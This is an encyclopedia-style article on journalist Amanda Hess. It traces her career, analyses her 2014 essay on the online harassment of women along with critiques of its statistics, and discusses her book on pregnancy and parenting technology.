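# Amanda Hess: career and writing on technology, from online harassment to AI toys

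## Hess's career: from Washington City Paper to The New York Times

Amanda Hess is an American journalist and a critic at large at The New York Times, where she writes essays about the internet and popular culture. She started at a weekly paper in Washington, D.C., then wrote for magazines and websites for several years before joining the Times in 2016. Three of her works are mainly about technology: a 2014 essay in the magazine *Pacific Standard* on the online harassment of women; the 2025 book *Second Life*, on technology in pregnancy and parenthood; and a 2025 Times essay on chatbots inside stuffed animals.

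Hess usually covers internet culture, meaning the habits, jokes, language, celebrities and conflicts that arise online. Reporters on this beat tend to care more about users than about machines. One described in Columbia Journalism Review looking for stories about human behaviour, such as how a platform changes what people care about or how an ordinary person gets famous on an app. Hess came to that kind of story by writing about sex and gender.

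### Washington, GOOD and freelance work

Hess graduated from George Washington University in 2007 with a degree in English and creative writing. The student newspaper, The GW Hatchet, lists her as a former arts writer. The earliest job listed in her biographies is at *Washington City Paper*, an alternative weekly. Penguin Random House's *Amanda Hess*, a publisher's biography, describes her as an arts and nightlife columnist there, while the Online News Association's *Amanda Hess*, a 2015 speaker's biography, mentions a column and blog about sex and gender. She seems to have done both. Neither biography gives a starting year, but she was writing long features by April 2010, when the paper ran her account of a woman named Hannah and a night in Washington when, officially, no rape took place.

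Hess next worked at TBD.com, a local news site. Most later biographies omit this job, but *NY Times names three David Carr fellows* (Roush, 2016) lists it. By November 2011 she was at *GOOD*, a socially conscious magazine, where she ran the lifestyle section. She profiled a male porn star for the magazine, and in March 2012 she used a press junket to Ecuador to ask whether shopping can be ethical.

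Hess's next venture was *Tomorrow*, a magazine about the future that ran for one issue. Hess (2024), in *About Amanda*, the biography on her website, says she and some friends founded it in 2013. But Longform, an archive of magazine journalism, dates her essay for it, about One Direction fans who write stories that romantically pair members of the band, to November 2012. If Longform has the month right, the magazine was already out, or at least partly online, before the year Hess gives.

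From mid-2012 until early 2014, she freelanced for *Wired*, *Elle*, *The Village Voice*, *ESPN the Magazine* and others. She extended her beat to sports in a July 2013 ESPN piece about how female athletes cope with having breasts. The anthology *Best American Sportswriting 2014* included the piece.

She also wrote about journalism for the Poynter Institute, which trains reporters. Poynter lists four pieces from 2012, on the whiteness of the authors whose books the Times reviewed, the reaction to Marissa Mayer's appointment as chief executive of Yahoo, the vulnerability of sources, and memes.

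Hess's meme article for Poynter (2012) begins with the presidential debate of 16 October 2012, in which Mitt Romney said he had "binders full of women" when looking for female candidates for his Massachusetts cabinet. Within a minute, Veronica De Souza, a 23-year-old social media manager, had registered a blog for jokes about the phrase. It had 3,000 followers half an hour later. The Obama campaign released a binder-themed advertisement the next day, and within 48 hours De Souza was on CNN.

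Hess thought reporters, including herself, were partly to blame for what followed. They followed Twitter constantly while watching debates, which made them likely to focus on a stray phrase and miss the main point. Reporters who chase memes may also be giving trivia to partisans, because most of the audience for the jokes had already decided how to vote. Among decided voters, 43 percent said they were following the election very closely, compared with 12 percent of undecided voters.

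Her case for doing it anyway rests on one good example. David Bernstein, a political reporter at the *Boston Phoenix*, used the joke to report that Romney had never asked for the binders and that a bipartisan women's group had put them together on its own initiative. The joke became better informed, and a campaign in which all four candidates on the two tickets were men had to spend some time on women in public office. Bernstein himself told Hess that he didn't really think such work changed minds. His example does show that a meme can bring a neglected subject into the news, which is a smaller claim but probably the one Hess needed.

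### Slate, 2014 to 2016

Hess joined the staff of the online magazine *Slate* in the first weeks of 2014. She was still a freelance contributor in mid-January, but by February the Hillman Foundation's *Amanda Hess Wins February Sidney Award*, announcing a prize for the harassment essay, called her a staff writer. An interview on the same page dates from after 28 January, since she mentions President Obama's recent State of the Union address, given that day.

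At *Slate* she wrote what Roush calls a reported column about the human side of internet culture. In August 2014 she wrote a long piece about Bryan Goldberg's website for women. Other writers had mocked the site at its launch, but a year later it had 15 million readers a month and employed several of its early critics. She also continued to do some magazine work, and in April 2014 ESPN published her story about a cheerleader who sued the Oakland Raiders over the minimum wage.

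Her report on the 24 November 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, the film studio, is the best example of the column's approach. The hackers wrecked the studio's network and published its files. The FBI blamed North Korea, whose leader dies on screen in the Sony comedy *The Interview*. Most coverage focused on executives' leaked emails and their opinions of film stars. In *Inside the Sony Hack*, Hess (2015) asked what the attack had been like for the other 7,000 or so people who worked there. She interviewed two dozen employees, former employees, contractors and others close to the studio.

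It had mostly been a lot of extra work. The telephone directory vanished, the cafeteria took only cash, and staff taped handwritten notices to the walls. One contractor who called about a missing cheque was asked, "Sorry, how much do we pay you?" A postproduction assistant on the television series *The Blacklist*, who already worked 12 to 15 hours a day, now had to wait each night for shooting to end in New York and then drive the footage across Los Angeles himself. One leaked spreadsheet exposed 3,803 Social Security numbers. Lower-paid staff worried most about identity theft, while better-paid colleagues bought a more expensive protection service than the one the company offered and kept making films.

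Hess was most surprised that the majority of the employees she spoke to said they had never searched the leaked documents. Some feared a second virus or a visit from the FBI, and many assumed that nothing in the executives' inboxes would concern them. This finding deserves some caution because two dozen people is a small sample, and people tend to underreport reading a colleague's stolen email, even anonymously. In the same article, Michael Lynton, then the studio's chief executive, complained of the "distressing" number of colleagues who had read his email.

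In June 2015, while Hess was at *Slate*, she won a Mirror Award, which Syracuse University gives for writing about the media. The *Pacific Standard* essay won for best single article in traditional media (Poynter, 2015).

### The David Carr Fellowship

The Times set up the David Carr Fellowship in memory of its media columnist, who died in 2015. The plan was to have one fellow at a time for two years. More than 600 people applied, and the paper took three: Hess, John Herrman of *The Awl* and Greg Howard of *Deadspin*. Some accounts date the fellowship to February 2016 and others to March, and both have a point. The Times announced the names on 23 February, and the fellows started on 15 March. (An author's note on the Sony article, which came out in November 2015, already calls Hess a Carr fellow. *Slate* must have updated it later.)

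Roush also reports that Herrman, who had covered technology for *Gizmodo* and *Popular Mechanics*, joined the media and business desks, while Hess joined Culture. So from the beginning the Times treated her subject as closer to film or music than to the business of Apple and Google.

In a passage from her application printed by Poynter (2016), Hess wrote that the idea behind most of her reporting was "that the Internet is real life." Real people fight and flirt there, and other real people decide how they get to do it and make money from them. Hess admits that this sounds obvious. She more or less applies the idea to a hack in the Sony article, and it lets her write about technology companies without saying much about the technology itself.

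One of her first pieces as a fellow, "For the Alt-Right, the Message Is in the Punctuation", appeared on 10 June 2016. The alt-right was a loose far-right movement that organised largely online. That spring its followers had been putting triple parentheses around the names of Jewish people on Twitter to mark them out for abuse. To outsiders this looked like a typing error, which is a good reason for newsrooms to employ someone who can interpret such things. Newsrooms may not have got much better at this since. The internet culture reporters in The Objective's *Do newsrooms need a memeologist?* (2025) think the mainstream press is ill-equipped to cover online trends or a kind of radicalisation that no longer looks the way it used to.

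Hess gave her fullest account of her trade in a June 2017 speech, "The stories we tell and the stories we don't", at a conference on how the press covers sexual violence (Hess, 2017). She did not discuss criticism as a job. Her main example was "A Rape on Campus", the 2014 *Rolling Stone* article about a gang rape at the University of Virginia that turned out never to have happened. The reporter had wanted an "emblematic" case. Other cases at the university had already been through a formal process and would have been suitable, but none was as dramatic, so she chose the most extreme story available and overlooked the problems with it.

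Hess then argued that the choice of story distorts the picture even when every fact is right. Reporters had written so much about rape at elite colleges that a senator could say women face a greater risk once they set foot on a campus. But Justice Department figures show that young women who are not in college are at greater risk. Hess attributed the focus on colleges to the fact that most journalists went to college, and some have daughters there. She recalled suggesting to an editor that a planned article on misogyny look beyond elite women, and the editor answering that everybody knew poorer women had to deal with it. But she said journalists don't write about those women enough to find out how misogyny works in their lives. She found it odd that some journalists are drawn to stories they already understand and then argue that only those stories are surprising.

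Hess did not claim to have settled whether a journalist's job is to show reality accurately or to hook readers with a dramatic story. She said she often tries to do both, and that the two aims conflict. She had also been the subject of such stories herself. After her harassment essay, broadcasters wanted to interview her as a victim and showed little interest in her as a reporter. She had made a similar point to Longform while she was at *Slate*, calling it strange "to become somebody else's story". This difficulty is greater for a writer who uses her own life as material, as Hess did in 2014 and again in *Second Life*.

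### "Internetting" and the critic's job

On 31 October 2017 the Times released the first episode of "Internetting with Amanda Hess", a video series about online culture. It had five episodes that season and five more in 2018, with three short extras, and ended on 24 October 2018. One episode was called "The Dark Art of Political Memes", and in January 2018 Hess explained her argument about political memes on WNYC, the New York public radio station.

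Hess said that memes are art, although no single artist makes them. A stock photograph of a man turning to look at a passing woman while his girlfriend glares at him becomes a meme when someone gives it a new context. After enough rounds, people are commenting on earlier versions of the joke, and a newcomer may not understand it at all. Political memes work the same way, and she saw a danger in them because memes can get attention without being informative. Her example was Donald Trump. Vladimir Putin has to go hunting or scuba diving to get his strongman photographs, while Trump's fans will make one for him by pasting his head onto a scene from *Braveheart*.

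Hess thought that people who make these memes are taking part in their democracy, and that the emotional bonds among them could be good. But she considered many of the memes antidemocratic because they are based on personality and feeling, not facts or policies. Her tone is darker than in 2012, when the worst she feared was inane coverage.

The Times had probably made her critic-at-large, the title she holds now, by the time the second season came out, though the exact date is unclear. She was still a Carr fellow in June 2017. WNYC's *Amanda Hess*, a list of her appearances on the station, calls her an "internet critic" that November. The earliest dated use of "critic-at-large" is from 2 August 2018, on NeueHouse's page for a party, *Internetting Launch Party with Amanda Hess of The New York Times* (2018). The Commonwealth Club (2018), which hosted her in San Francisco the following month,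 called her just "Critic", and so did her Online News Association profile in January 2019. These are weak evidence against the earlier date, because people shorten titles and WNYC was still calling her a "culture critic" in 2025. The best guess is that she got the title in the summer of 2018, and 2019 is the latest possible year.

Most newspaper critics review new work in one art form, while a critic at large writes essays across the whole of culture. Another critic at large, Jason Farago, has reported from opera houses and underground nightclubs in more than a dozen foreign countries, according to The New York Times' *Jason Farago*. The paper seems to want more writing of this sort. TheWrap's *NYT Shuffles Culture Department, Reassigns 4 Critics* describes a 2025 memo in which the culture editor, Sia Michel, moved four critics out of their single-art posts and spoke of wanting to "expand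 beyond the traditional review".

A technology reporter covering the same app as a critic at large has to find out what the company is doing, how the product works and who might regulate it, ideally before rivals do. The critic can write about it later, and readers judge the essay by whether its interpretation holds up. Hess does report, as the Sony article shows, but her essays are usually stronger on what a technology means to the people using it than on how it works or how many people it affects.

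Much of Hess's writing is not about technology. In September 2019 she profiled Tina Turner, who was in a Swiss chateau with no obligations while a Broadway musical told the story of her life. In May 2021 she profiled Sinead O'Connor, who tore up a photograph of the pope on *Saturday Night Live* in 1992. People usually say this derailed O'Connor's life, and Hess asks in the profile whether the opposite might be true. In December 2023 she wrote about the fathers in children's cartoons.

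The title also appears in the listing for her one identifiable Front Page Award, a prize for women in New York journalism. Hess's website mentions more than one such award, but Hachette's author biography, *Amanda Hess*, mentions only one, for criticism. This must be the award listed in the Newswomen's Club of New York's *The 2019 Front Page Awards* (2019), where she appears under opinion and criticism. Other winners are listed with the headlines of their articles, but Hess is listed only as "Culture Critic at Large", so the judges may have been honouring a year's work rather than a single essay. As of late 2026, Penguin Random House still lists her as critic at large.

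## The 2014 essay on the online harassment of women

Hess was still a freelancer when *Pacific Standard* put her essay on the cover of its January/February 2014 issue. It was titled "Women Aren't Welcome Here" in print but is better known by its online title, "Why Women Aren't Welcome on the Internet". The essay is about online harassment, or repeated abuse over the internet, which ranges from insults to stalking and threats that may be crimes. Hess argues that women receive the worst of this abuse, that the people who could stop it rarely take it seriously, and that women therefore can't work or speak online on the same terms as men.

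### The argument

The essay opens in Palm Springs, California, where Hess was on holiday. At 5:30 one morning a friend texted her that somebody seemed to have created a Twitter account just to send her death threats. The user, "headlessfemalepig", had sent her seven tweets a few hours earlier. In the passages that The Good Men Project reprinted, he claims to have served 12 years for killing a woman, says he lives in Hess's state, and promises to find her, rape her and behead her. Hess called the police. When she explained her career and the tweets to the officer who came, he asked her what Twitter was.

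Hess later told the Hillman Foundation that she found the question both funny and frustrating, and that reporting the crime soon turned into reporting a story. She didn't think her case was unusual, and said in WNYC's *Being a Woman, Online* that it "just makes me a woman with an Internet connection".

The officer's ignorance was not the only problem with the police. The Mennonite picked out Hess's point that a police department covers one area, while a harasser can be anywhere. Officers also tend to tell women to log off. When Catherine Mayer of *Time* received a bomb threat on Twitter, the police unanimously advised her to take a break from the site, and Mayer thought they saw Twitter as a waste of time at best. Hess replies that she needs the internet for work, for keeping up with friends and sometimes for contacting the police. In *A New Civil Rights Issue*, Lindsay Beyerstein, who judged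 the Hillman prize, added that journalists supposedly need a social media presence to succeed, so a woman who leaves Twitter because of threats may be hurting her career.

Twitter let people register under false names, and a user who lost one account could open another. It also offered buttons for blocking and reporting abusers, but Hess told the Hillman Foundation that these mostly help a victim ignore the person threatening her. If Twitter deletes the tweets, the victim has a harder time proving that anyone threatened her. She also can't easily identify the person, because that takes subpoenas and court orders, which she can't get without help from the authorities. Twitter could presumably keep copies of what it deletes, but this would only help if a police officer asked for them.

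Hess did not claim to know how Twitter should prevent abuse, but she thought technology companies were using some of the best minds in the country to provide dinner, cabs and dates on demand while ignoring bigger social problems. She also thought they would understand their users better if they hired more women. Nathan Jurgenson, a sociologist of social media, asks in the essay why engineers in California get to decide what counts as harassment for the whole world. A more mixed staff would plausibly have noticed the problem sooner, but Hess gave the Hillman Foundation no example of a company where this had happened.

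Some commentators also dismissed the threats. Jim Pagels, Hess's colleague at *Slate*, wrote that anyone who had spent ten minutes online knew they were "entirely toothless". The journalist David Margolick called them "frivolous frat-boy rants" on NPR. Danielle Citron, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, had described this reaction in a 2009 article. *Why Women Aren’t Welcome on the Internet*, Stanford CIS's excerpt of Hess's essay, cites Citron's finding that people routinely treat harassers as "juvenile pranksters" and their victims as oversensitive.

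Hess's argument would hold even if Pagels were right about nearly every threat, because most of the harms she describes come from receiving threats, whether or not anyone carries them out. A woman who takes them seriously spends time on them, and may lose wages and pay for lawyers and online protection services. Hess once got an order of protection against a persistent stalker, but it took several trips to court and lasted a year. The feminist writer Jessica Valenti changed her bank accounts and stopped advertising her public appearances, according to Flavorwire's *Online Harassment and the Cruel Paradox of Being a Woman*. Hess called all this a "tax on women's participation on the internet".

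### The civil-rights approach

Hess's remedy comes from Citron, who argues that online abuse of women is discrimination because it denies them equal access to work and public life. The main precedent for this civil-rights approach is a 1981 lawsuit, which Pacific Standard's *Editor's Letter* (2014) recounts. Vietnamese fishermen in Texas sued the Ku Klux Klan for trying to scare them out of Galveston Bay, and won because the Klansmen had interfered with their right to make a living.

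Citron thinks the abuse of women online has come to resemble this. American law already covers threats of force meant to impede people's livelihoods because of their race or religion, but not their gender. It also protects women from sexual harassment at work and in education, but not from its equivalent online. Citron and Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami, wanted to extend both protections. Citron admitted that changing the statutes would be a "Sisyphean task".

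Citron also thought that a law could do good without many prosecutions. In *Law's Expressive Value in Combating Cyber Gender Harassment*, she argues that the law's more important role here may be to condemn the abuse and so change what people consider acceptable. This makes the proposal easier to defend, since its success wouldn't depend entirely on catching harassers.

The comparison with Texas has weak points, though. The Klansmen made sustained threats in person and the fishermen knew whom to sue, while Hess had seven tweets from a pseudonym. A new right to sue is of little use without an identified defendant, so somebody would still have to investigate, which the police in Palm Springs seemed unprepared to do. It would also be hard to show that a man who wants to frighten a stranger means to interfere with her job.

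The Dish's *Virtual Harassment* (2014) collected responses to the essay, including one from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who raised two further legal problems. He said that courts would probably hold that the Constitution protects some online harassment as speech, and that Congress had good reasons for exempting companies such as Twitter from liability for what their users write. Lee thought Citron's framing might motivate people but that the lawsuits could become a "quagmire". A sociology student who had suffered similar abuse wrote to *Pacific Standard* with a different worry, that people could use harassment laws against writers like Hess. The student cited Patti Adler, a Colorado sociologist whose university had investigated her over how she taught a class about prostitution.

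Citron replied to the free-speech objection in her 2014 book, *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace*. In an extract in The Nation's *There Is No Constitutional Right to Harass Women Online*, she says civil rights protect the freedom to express oneself, as well as to make a living and get an education. So both harassers and the women they target have speech interests. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which insults a judge should allow.

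### The two main figures

Hess told the Hillman Foundation that, as far as she knew, nobody had done any great direct research on people who suffer or commit online harassment, so she had looked for studies that "pointed at the issue sideways". Two of her figures spread particularly widely.

One of the essay's statistics came from Working to Halt Online Abuse, a volunteer group that helps victims. Of the 3,787 people who reported harassment to it from 2000 to 2012, 72.5 percent were female. The group counts only people who asked it for help, which men may be less likely to do, and who filled in a voluntary section about themselves. Help Net Security's *Latest Cyberstalking Statistics Released* puts the group's caseload at 50 to 100 a week in 2002, but only 218 people completed the questionnaire that year, roughly 4 to 8 percent of cases.

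The proportion of victims who were women also fell from 80 percent in 2012 to 60 percent in 2013, according to Working to Halt Online Abuse (2014). The group's president attributed the drop to more men coming forward. If that is right, the figure partly measures willingness to report. More than half of the 2013 victims already had some relationship with their harasser, most often as an ex-partner. Harassment by someone the victim knows is a serious problem, but it differs somewhat from the harassment in Hess's essay, in which a stranger targets a journalist.

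The group's experience also complicates Hess's account of the remedy. It resolved almost 70 percent of its 2013 cases by contacting the online services, and its president thought most victims were wrong to start with the police or a lawyer. If "resolved" means a company took the material down, Hess would say the victim got some peace but may have lost her evidence.

The other figure is much better. Hess wrote that chat-room accounts with feminine names drew about 100 threatening or sexually explicit messages a day, against 3.7 for accounts with masculine names. She credited this to the University of Michigan in her Hillman interview, but the essay has it right: the researchers were at the University of Maryland. (Citron's 2009 article appeared in the *Michigan Law Review*, which may be how the two got mixed up.)

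The study is Meyer and Cukier's *Assessing the Attack Threat due to IRC Channels* (2006). Robert Meyer, a second-year engineering student, and his professor, Michel Cukier, were studying security on Internet Relay Chat, an old system of text chat rooms. They had expected automated accounts, or bots, to attract more attacks if they talked than if they stayed silent, but this turned out to be false. Meyer noticed, however, that one bot with a female name had a much larger log file than the others in its room. The researchers then redesigned the experiment with equal numbers of male, female and ambiguous names, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gender bias discovery was accidental* (2006).

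Meyer and Cukier logged in bots and human researchers under these names and recorded the private messages they received. Bots with ambiguous names, such as Nightwolf, got about 25 malicious messages a day, and the human researchers had similar results, according to the Associated Press wire story *Study* (2015), which must date from 2006. Meyer and Cukier concluded that people were choosing their targets, since automated attacks would have hit everyone in the room.

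Sources disagree about the size of the effect. The University of Maryland (2006) gave the average for female names as 163 messages a day rather than 100, without explaining the higher number. It also said that female names received 25 times as many malicious messages as male "or ambiguous" ones, which can't be right for the ambiguous names if the Associated Press figures are correct. The comparison with male names is about the same either way, since 100 is 27 times 3.7.

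The researchers assigned the names themselves, so differences in how women behave or report harassment cannot explain the gap. But "malicious" covered sexual propositions as well as threats, and the university's milder examples include a man asking whether the user was horny and another offering $150 an hour for "intimate services". The experiment also took place in chat rooms in 2006, where strangers often knew nothing about a user except a name. It shows that a female name alone can attract sexual messages, but it is weak evidence of how often women on Twitter received threats in 2014.

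### Cathy Young's objections

The journalist Cathy Young made the most thorough criticism in *Is There a Cyber War on Women?*, published in Reason a month after the essay. She accepted that many women suffer severe harassment, but doubted that it was specifically a women's problem or common enough to keep women off the internet.

Many of her objections are about data. She calculated that the volunteer group's figures amounted to 288 women a year, argued that this hardly suggested an epidemic, and noted that only about a fifth of the reports involved threats of violence. Her arithmetic is wrong. Over 13 years, 72.5 percent of 3,787 people is about 211 women a year, and 288 is close to the yearly figure for both sexes. The group never counted most of the people it helped, so its total can't show whether harassment is rare or common, though the correct number would otherwise have helped her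 case.

Her criticism of Hess's use of a Pew Research Center survey was stronger. Hess had cited its finding that 5 percent of women who used the internet had got into physical danger because of something that happened online. The figure for men was 3 percent. Hess left out that 13 percent of women and 11 percent of men in the same survey said someone had stalked or harassed them online, a gap within the margin of error.

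Young also found that Hess had repeated a mistaken Pew claim that participation in chats and discussion groups fell from 28 to 17 percent of internet users between 2000 and 2005 "entirely" because women left. Pew's data showed that men's participation also rose and fell, and a Pew researcher told Young that the organisation would clarify the wording. The claim was Hess's most direct statistical evidence that abuse drives women away. Young added that women used social media more than men did.

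Young also complained that Hess and her supporters grouped serious threats with ordinary trolling and petty insults. The two call for different responses, and counting them together makes the danger look larger. This criticism is fair to the wider debate, where people did move quickly from discussing death threats to discussing rude comments. It is less fair to Hess, whom Young herself describes as looking mainly at harassment and threats.

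Young then gave a long list of male victims. Opponents had sent police to several male bloggers' homes by falsely reporting killings, and a former student had stalked the novelist James Lasdun for years. Women were sometimes the harassers. Hess mentioned the arrest of three men for threatening Caroline Criado-Perez, who had campaigned to put a woman on British banknotes, but left out Isabella Sorley, one of the two people who pleaded guilty. Young thought that people treated abuse of men as unremarkable, and that asking for special protection for women would reinforce the idea that they are weak.

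Finally, Young feared for legitimate speech. A Toronto man was then on trial for criminally harassing three feminists on Twitter, although prosecutors accepted that none of his tweets contained threats. Within days of promising to remove "gender-based hate", Facebook took down a graphic disputing a statistic about rape. Neither case involved American civil-rights law, but the second shows how quickly a rule against abuse can lead to the removal of an argument. Young did want remedies for real threats and stalking, whatever the victim's sex. She did not discuss the Maryland experiment, the best evidence against her position.

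Citron and Penney (2019), in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, later reported new evidence relevant to the speech objection, finding that laws against online harassment make women more willing to express themselves online. Citron is not a neutral party, however. Even if the finding is correct, such laws might still suppress some legitimate speech by other people, which was Young's concern.

### Harassment by sex and type

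The most recent large American survey that compares men and women on each kind of harassment is Pew Research Center's *The State of Online Harassment*, which has data from 2020. These are the shares of adults who said they had ever experienced each kind online:

| Experience | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Any harassment | 43% | 38% |
| Offensive name-calling | 35% | 26% |
| Physical threats | 16% | 11% |
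| Stalking | 9% | 13% |
| Sexual harassment | 5% | 16% |
| Sexual harassment, adults under 35 | 11% | 33% |

Young was right that men get plenty of abuse. They report slightly more overall and more physical threats, and the Pew Research Center found no difference between the sexes in the share who had experienced any severe kind. But women report about three times as much sexual harassment, and about half of harassed women think their gender was a reason for it, compared with 18 percent of harassed men. Pew also found that harassed women were three times as likely as harassed men to call their latest experience extremely upsetting. Australian figures show a similar pattern. Nuzzo's *Online Harassment Victimization* reports that 28.9 percent of women and 19.3 percent of men had experienced sexual and image-based abuse, while men were somewhat more likely to have experienced harassing behaviour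 in general.

Hess's claim holds for sexual abuse and, to a lesser extent, for stalking, but not for harassment as a whole. Pew's questions can't fully test the claim because they count someone who received one threat the same as someone who received hundreds. Hess was also writing largely about female journalists, who may well get far more abuse than their male colleagues even though ordinary men and women are harassed at about the same rate.

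Newer surveys don't help much with the comparison. ADL (2024), an American anti-hate organisation, found that 22 percent of Americans had experienced severe harassment on social media in the past year, up from 18 percent in 2023. Incogni (2026), a company that sells privacy services, surveyed 10,000 American women but no men. Nearly 13 percent had feared for their physical safety because of online harassment, according to NOW's *Online Abuse of Women Escalating*, and those who had experienced harassment were much more likely to censor themselves or go offline. The survey supports Hess's point about participation better than the chat-room statistic she used, but it doesn't show whether men react the same way.

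### Reception

In Pacific Standard's *Social Networking*, a round-up of letters and comments, the editors called the reader response to the essay their biggest ever. The magazine also ran a week of personal stories from readers. Nearly 7,000 people signed a petition for police training in online harassment. One writer tweeted the essay at her local police department and learned that the department had already read it.

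Some of the best-known responses came from men who said they hadn't understood the problem. Conor Friedersdorf of *The Atlantic* had once read Megan McArdle's mail while filling in on her blog. He had brushed off death threats against himself, but the messages to McArdle shocked him, and he was fairly certain that such abuse had led many women to avoid journalism. His experience is a good explanation of why men might underestimate the problem, though he was guessing about the women who left. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *Times*, called the essay a candidate for the most troubling of the year and said that ridding the internet of the worst misogyny was ultimately a task for men. Young thought this was chivalry that treated women as fragile. The New Republic's *Online Harassment* criticised both men's pieces as well-intentioned but marked by some of the habits that had caused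 the trouble.

Another reader said that Hess should have interviewed women of colour and trans women. Sarah Jeong, then a law student at Harvard, objected to dividing people into male perpetrators and female victims, and asked whether supporters of the civil-rights approach wanted "tone-policing, but with actual police".

No law or platform rule clearly traces back to the essay, but it seems to have had some influence on research. Hot Air's *The imminent death of the Internet troll* (2014) says that a year of steady coverage began with Hess's piece, and that the growing attention was part of the reason Pew ran its first full survey of online harassment that year. Hess had complained that direct research didn't exist, and the surveys that followed showed that she was wrong on some points.

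The essay won the Hillman Foundation's Sidney Award in February 2014 and the National Magazine Award for Public Interest in 2015. Hess complained to Longform that MSNBC and CNN wanted to talk "only a tiny bit about the story I'd written". The essay opens with the threats against her, which probably made it easier for producers to book her as a victim rather than as a reporter.

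## "Second Life": pregnancy and parenthood through technology

Doubleday published Hess's first book, *Second Life: Having a Child in the Digital Age*, on 6 May 2025. It combines a memoir of her first pregnancy and early years as a parent with reporting on the products she used. Hess introduces it as "an account of a relationship with technology", as Burghardt (2025) notes in *Review of Amanda Hess's Second life*. She argues that apps, tests and nursery gadgets offer anxious parents a control over their children that nobody can have. She also thinks these products pass on old and rather ugly ideas about which children parents should want.

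Hess told Mother Jones that even before she was pregnant she had wanted to write a nonfiction book in which technologies were characters. The first of them is a period tracker.

### The app and the advertisements

The app Flo records a user's menstrual cycle, and its marketing promises to "become an expert on you". Hess used it to predict her periods and then to conceive. In *Having a Child in the Digital Age*, a 2025 radio interview with On the Media, she says the app looked like a preteen's diary until she switched on pregnancy mode, when it became "a disciplinary program" with daily or weekly instructions. She checked it about ten times a day. She told NPR's *Fresh Air*, in an interview that Michigan Public published as *From apps to gadgets, 'Second Life' considers how tech is changing having a baby*, that she wasn't changing her diet or doing anything else with the information. She wanted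 reassurance that she was doing all right.

Flo also showed her a computer-generated fetus that grew as the weeks passed. Hess felt she was looking inside her own body, although tens of millions of users get the same cartoon. She traces this kind of picture to Lennart Nilsson, a Swedish photographer whose image of a supposedly living fetus appeared on the cover of *Life* in 1965. When she bought a copy, she learned from a note inside that surgeons had already removed the fetus from its mother. Anti-abortion activists later used the photograph anyway.

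Hess prefers a rival app, Clue, which draws the fetus as a shaky sketch and doesn't assume that the user is thrilled. Clue's co-founder, Ida Tin, told her that the app had not always been good at making money. Hess thinks this is partly why Clue is better (Leonard, 2025, *Amanda Hess on free birth, “momtech,” and her book Second Life*).

Advertisers learned about the pregnancy almost at once. After a positive test, Hess searched for what to do next and opened a page on the health site WebMD. She later retraced her steps and found that the page had let 74 advertising companies track her, stored 153 cookies in her browser and sent information to Facebook. About a day after the first search, Instagram was showing her ads for prenatal vitamins and maternity dresses.

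This doesn't prove that the WebMD page was responsible. Burghardt dates the surge in advertising from the switch to pregnancy mode in Flo, which probably happened close to the WebMD visit. The count of 74 comes from the repeat visit, so Hess can't know how many companies followed her the first time. Her main point still holds, though. Technology companies often say they keep no record of who is pregnant, and she replies that they don't need one, because an automated system can pick out people who make searches like hers.

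Hess also looked into what the data was worth. Brokers sell due dates by the thousand for about a tenth of a cent each, less than they charge for the name of someone who bought a Donald Trump chess set. She had been a little flattered to think of herself as valuable to advertisers, and her due date seemed to her the most interesting fact her body had ever produced.

### How a scan turned a child into risks and images

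Hess's early tests were normal. One was a noninvasive prenatal test (NIPT), which checks fragments of fetal DNA in the mother's blood for signs of a chromosomal condition. She also learned the baby's sex from it, her first fact about him as a person. Hess concluded from this that "there is no such thing as neutral information," a line the genetic counsellor Isabella Holland quotes in her NSGC Perspectives article *Between Data and Personhood*.

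In the summer of 2020, when Hess was 29 weeks pregnant, a routine ultrasound took an hour. The doctor saw that the fetus kept sticking out its tongue and suspected Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome, a rare growth disorder that can enlarge the tongue and raises the risk of some childhood cancers. He wrote down the name and told her not to google it. Covid rules had kept her husband out of the room, but Hess mostly remembers wishing she had her phone.

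Confirming the diagnosis took another month. A second doctor thought the baby's brain might be severely underdeveloped, and Hess waited a week for an MRI, which showed that the brain was normal. When she asked a genetic counsellor which disorders the proposed tests covered, the counsellor said there were too many to list in one document. Her own medical chart also included labels such as "Advanced maternal age" and "Anxiety during pregnancy". According to The New Yorker's *Screen Time* (2025), extensive testing found no genetic or environmental cause for the condition, but Hess still felt she was to blame.

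When Hess searched for the syndrome online, she found tabloid stories, and Reddit threads in which people were cruel about the existence of babies with it. One influencer suggested that mothers caused it by figuratively biting their tongues during pregnancy. Hess knew this was ludicrous but half believed it. In Ackermann (2025), *Nothing Brings You Closer To Your Phone Than Pregnancy*, she describes looking up photographs of affected children and then strangers' reactions to them, to learn what society "really thought about my child". She also searched Flo's user forums for "abnormality" and found no results.

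When her doctors recommended a caesarean, Hess started crying. She had done so much research by then that she was afraid to meet her son. The fear went away when he was born. "He was a person, finally, who I had a real relationship with," she told *Fresh Air*. In Lindsay's interview, *Amanda Hess on the extremely-online parent*, Hess says that what she had found online took disability "completely outside of its human context".

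This is plausible. Someone who searches for a syndrome finds photographs of children chosen because they have it, and a pregnant woman knows too little about her own child to balance those images. After the birth, the syndrome was one of many things Hess knew about the baby she was looking after.

But most of what she had learned was true. The first doctor was right, and the diagnosis put her in touch with specialists who could advise on reducing the risks from the moment of birth. Holland also points out that medical care in pregnancy has reduced deaths among mothers and infants. The case is therefore much stronger against the searching than against the scan. It also offers little help to a woman who is seven months pregnant and can't meet her baby yet.

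Hess is more persuasive about the false alarm. She was terrified, then hugely relieved to hear that her son's brain was normal, and later wondered how this experience affects the way parents see disability. Many people go through something similar when a NIPT flags a condition and a more direct test rules it out. Even a good screening test produces many false alarms when the condition is rare. Hess thinks most parents who buy the tests are really buying reassurance that their children are "normal".

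### Patient groups and freebirth

The internet did help Hess once she had a diagnosis. Families affected by the syndrome have Facebook groups with thousands of members, a community that couldn't exist in any one place because the condition is so rare. Hess found the numbers alone comforting. This is the book's best evidence against a simple anti-technology reading, and it involves Facebook, the same company that had received data about her WebMD visit.

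Hess was less sure about "medical moms", who post about their children's illnesses and hospital stays. She had once found them distasteful. After caring for a sick child herself, she understood why a parent whose life consists of such care would talk about it, but she still thinks the posts expose children who can't object.

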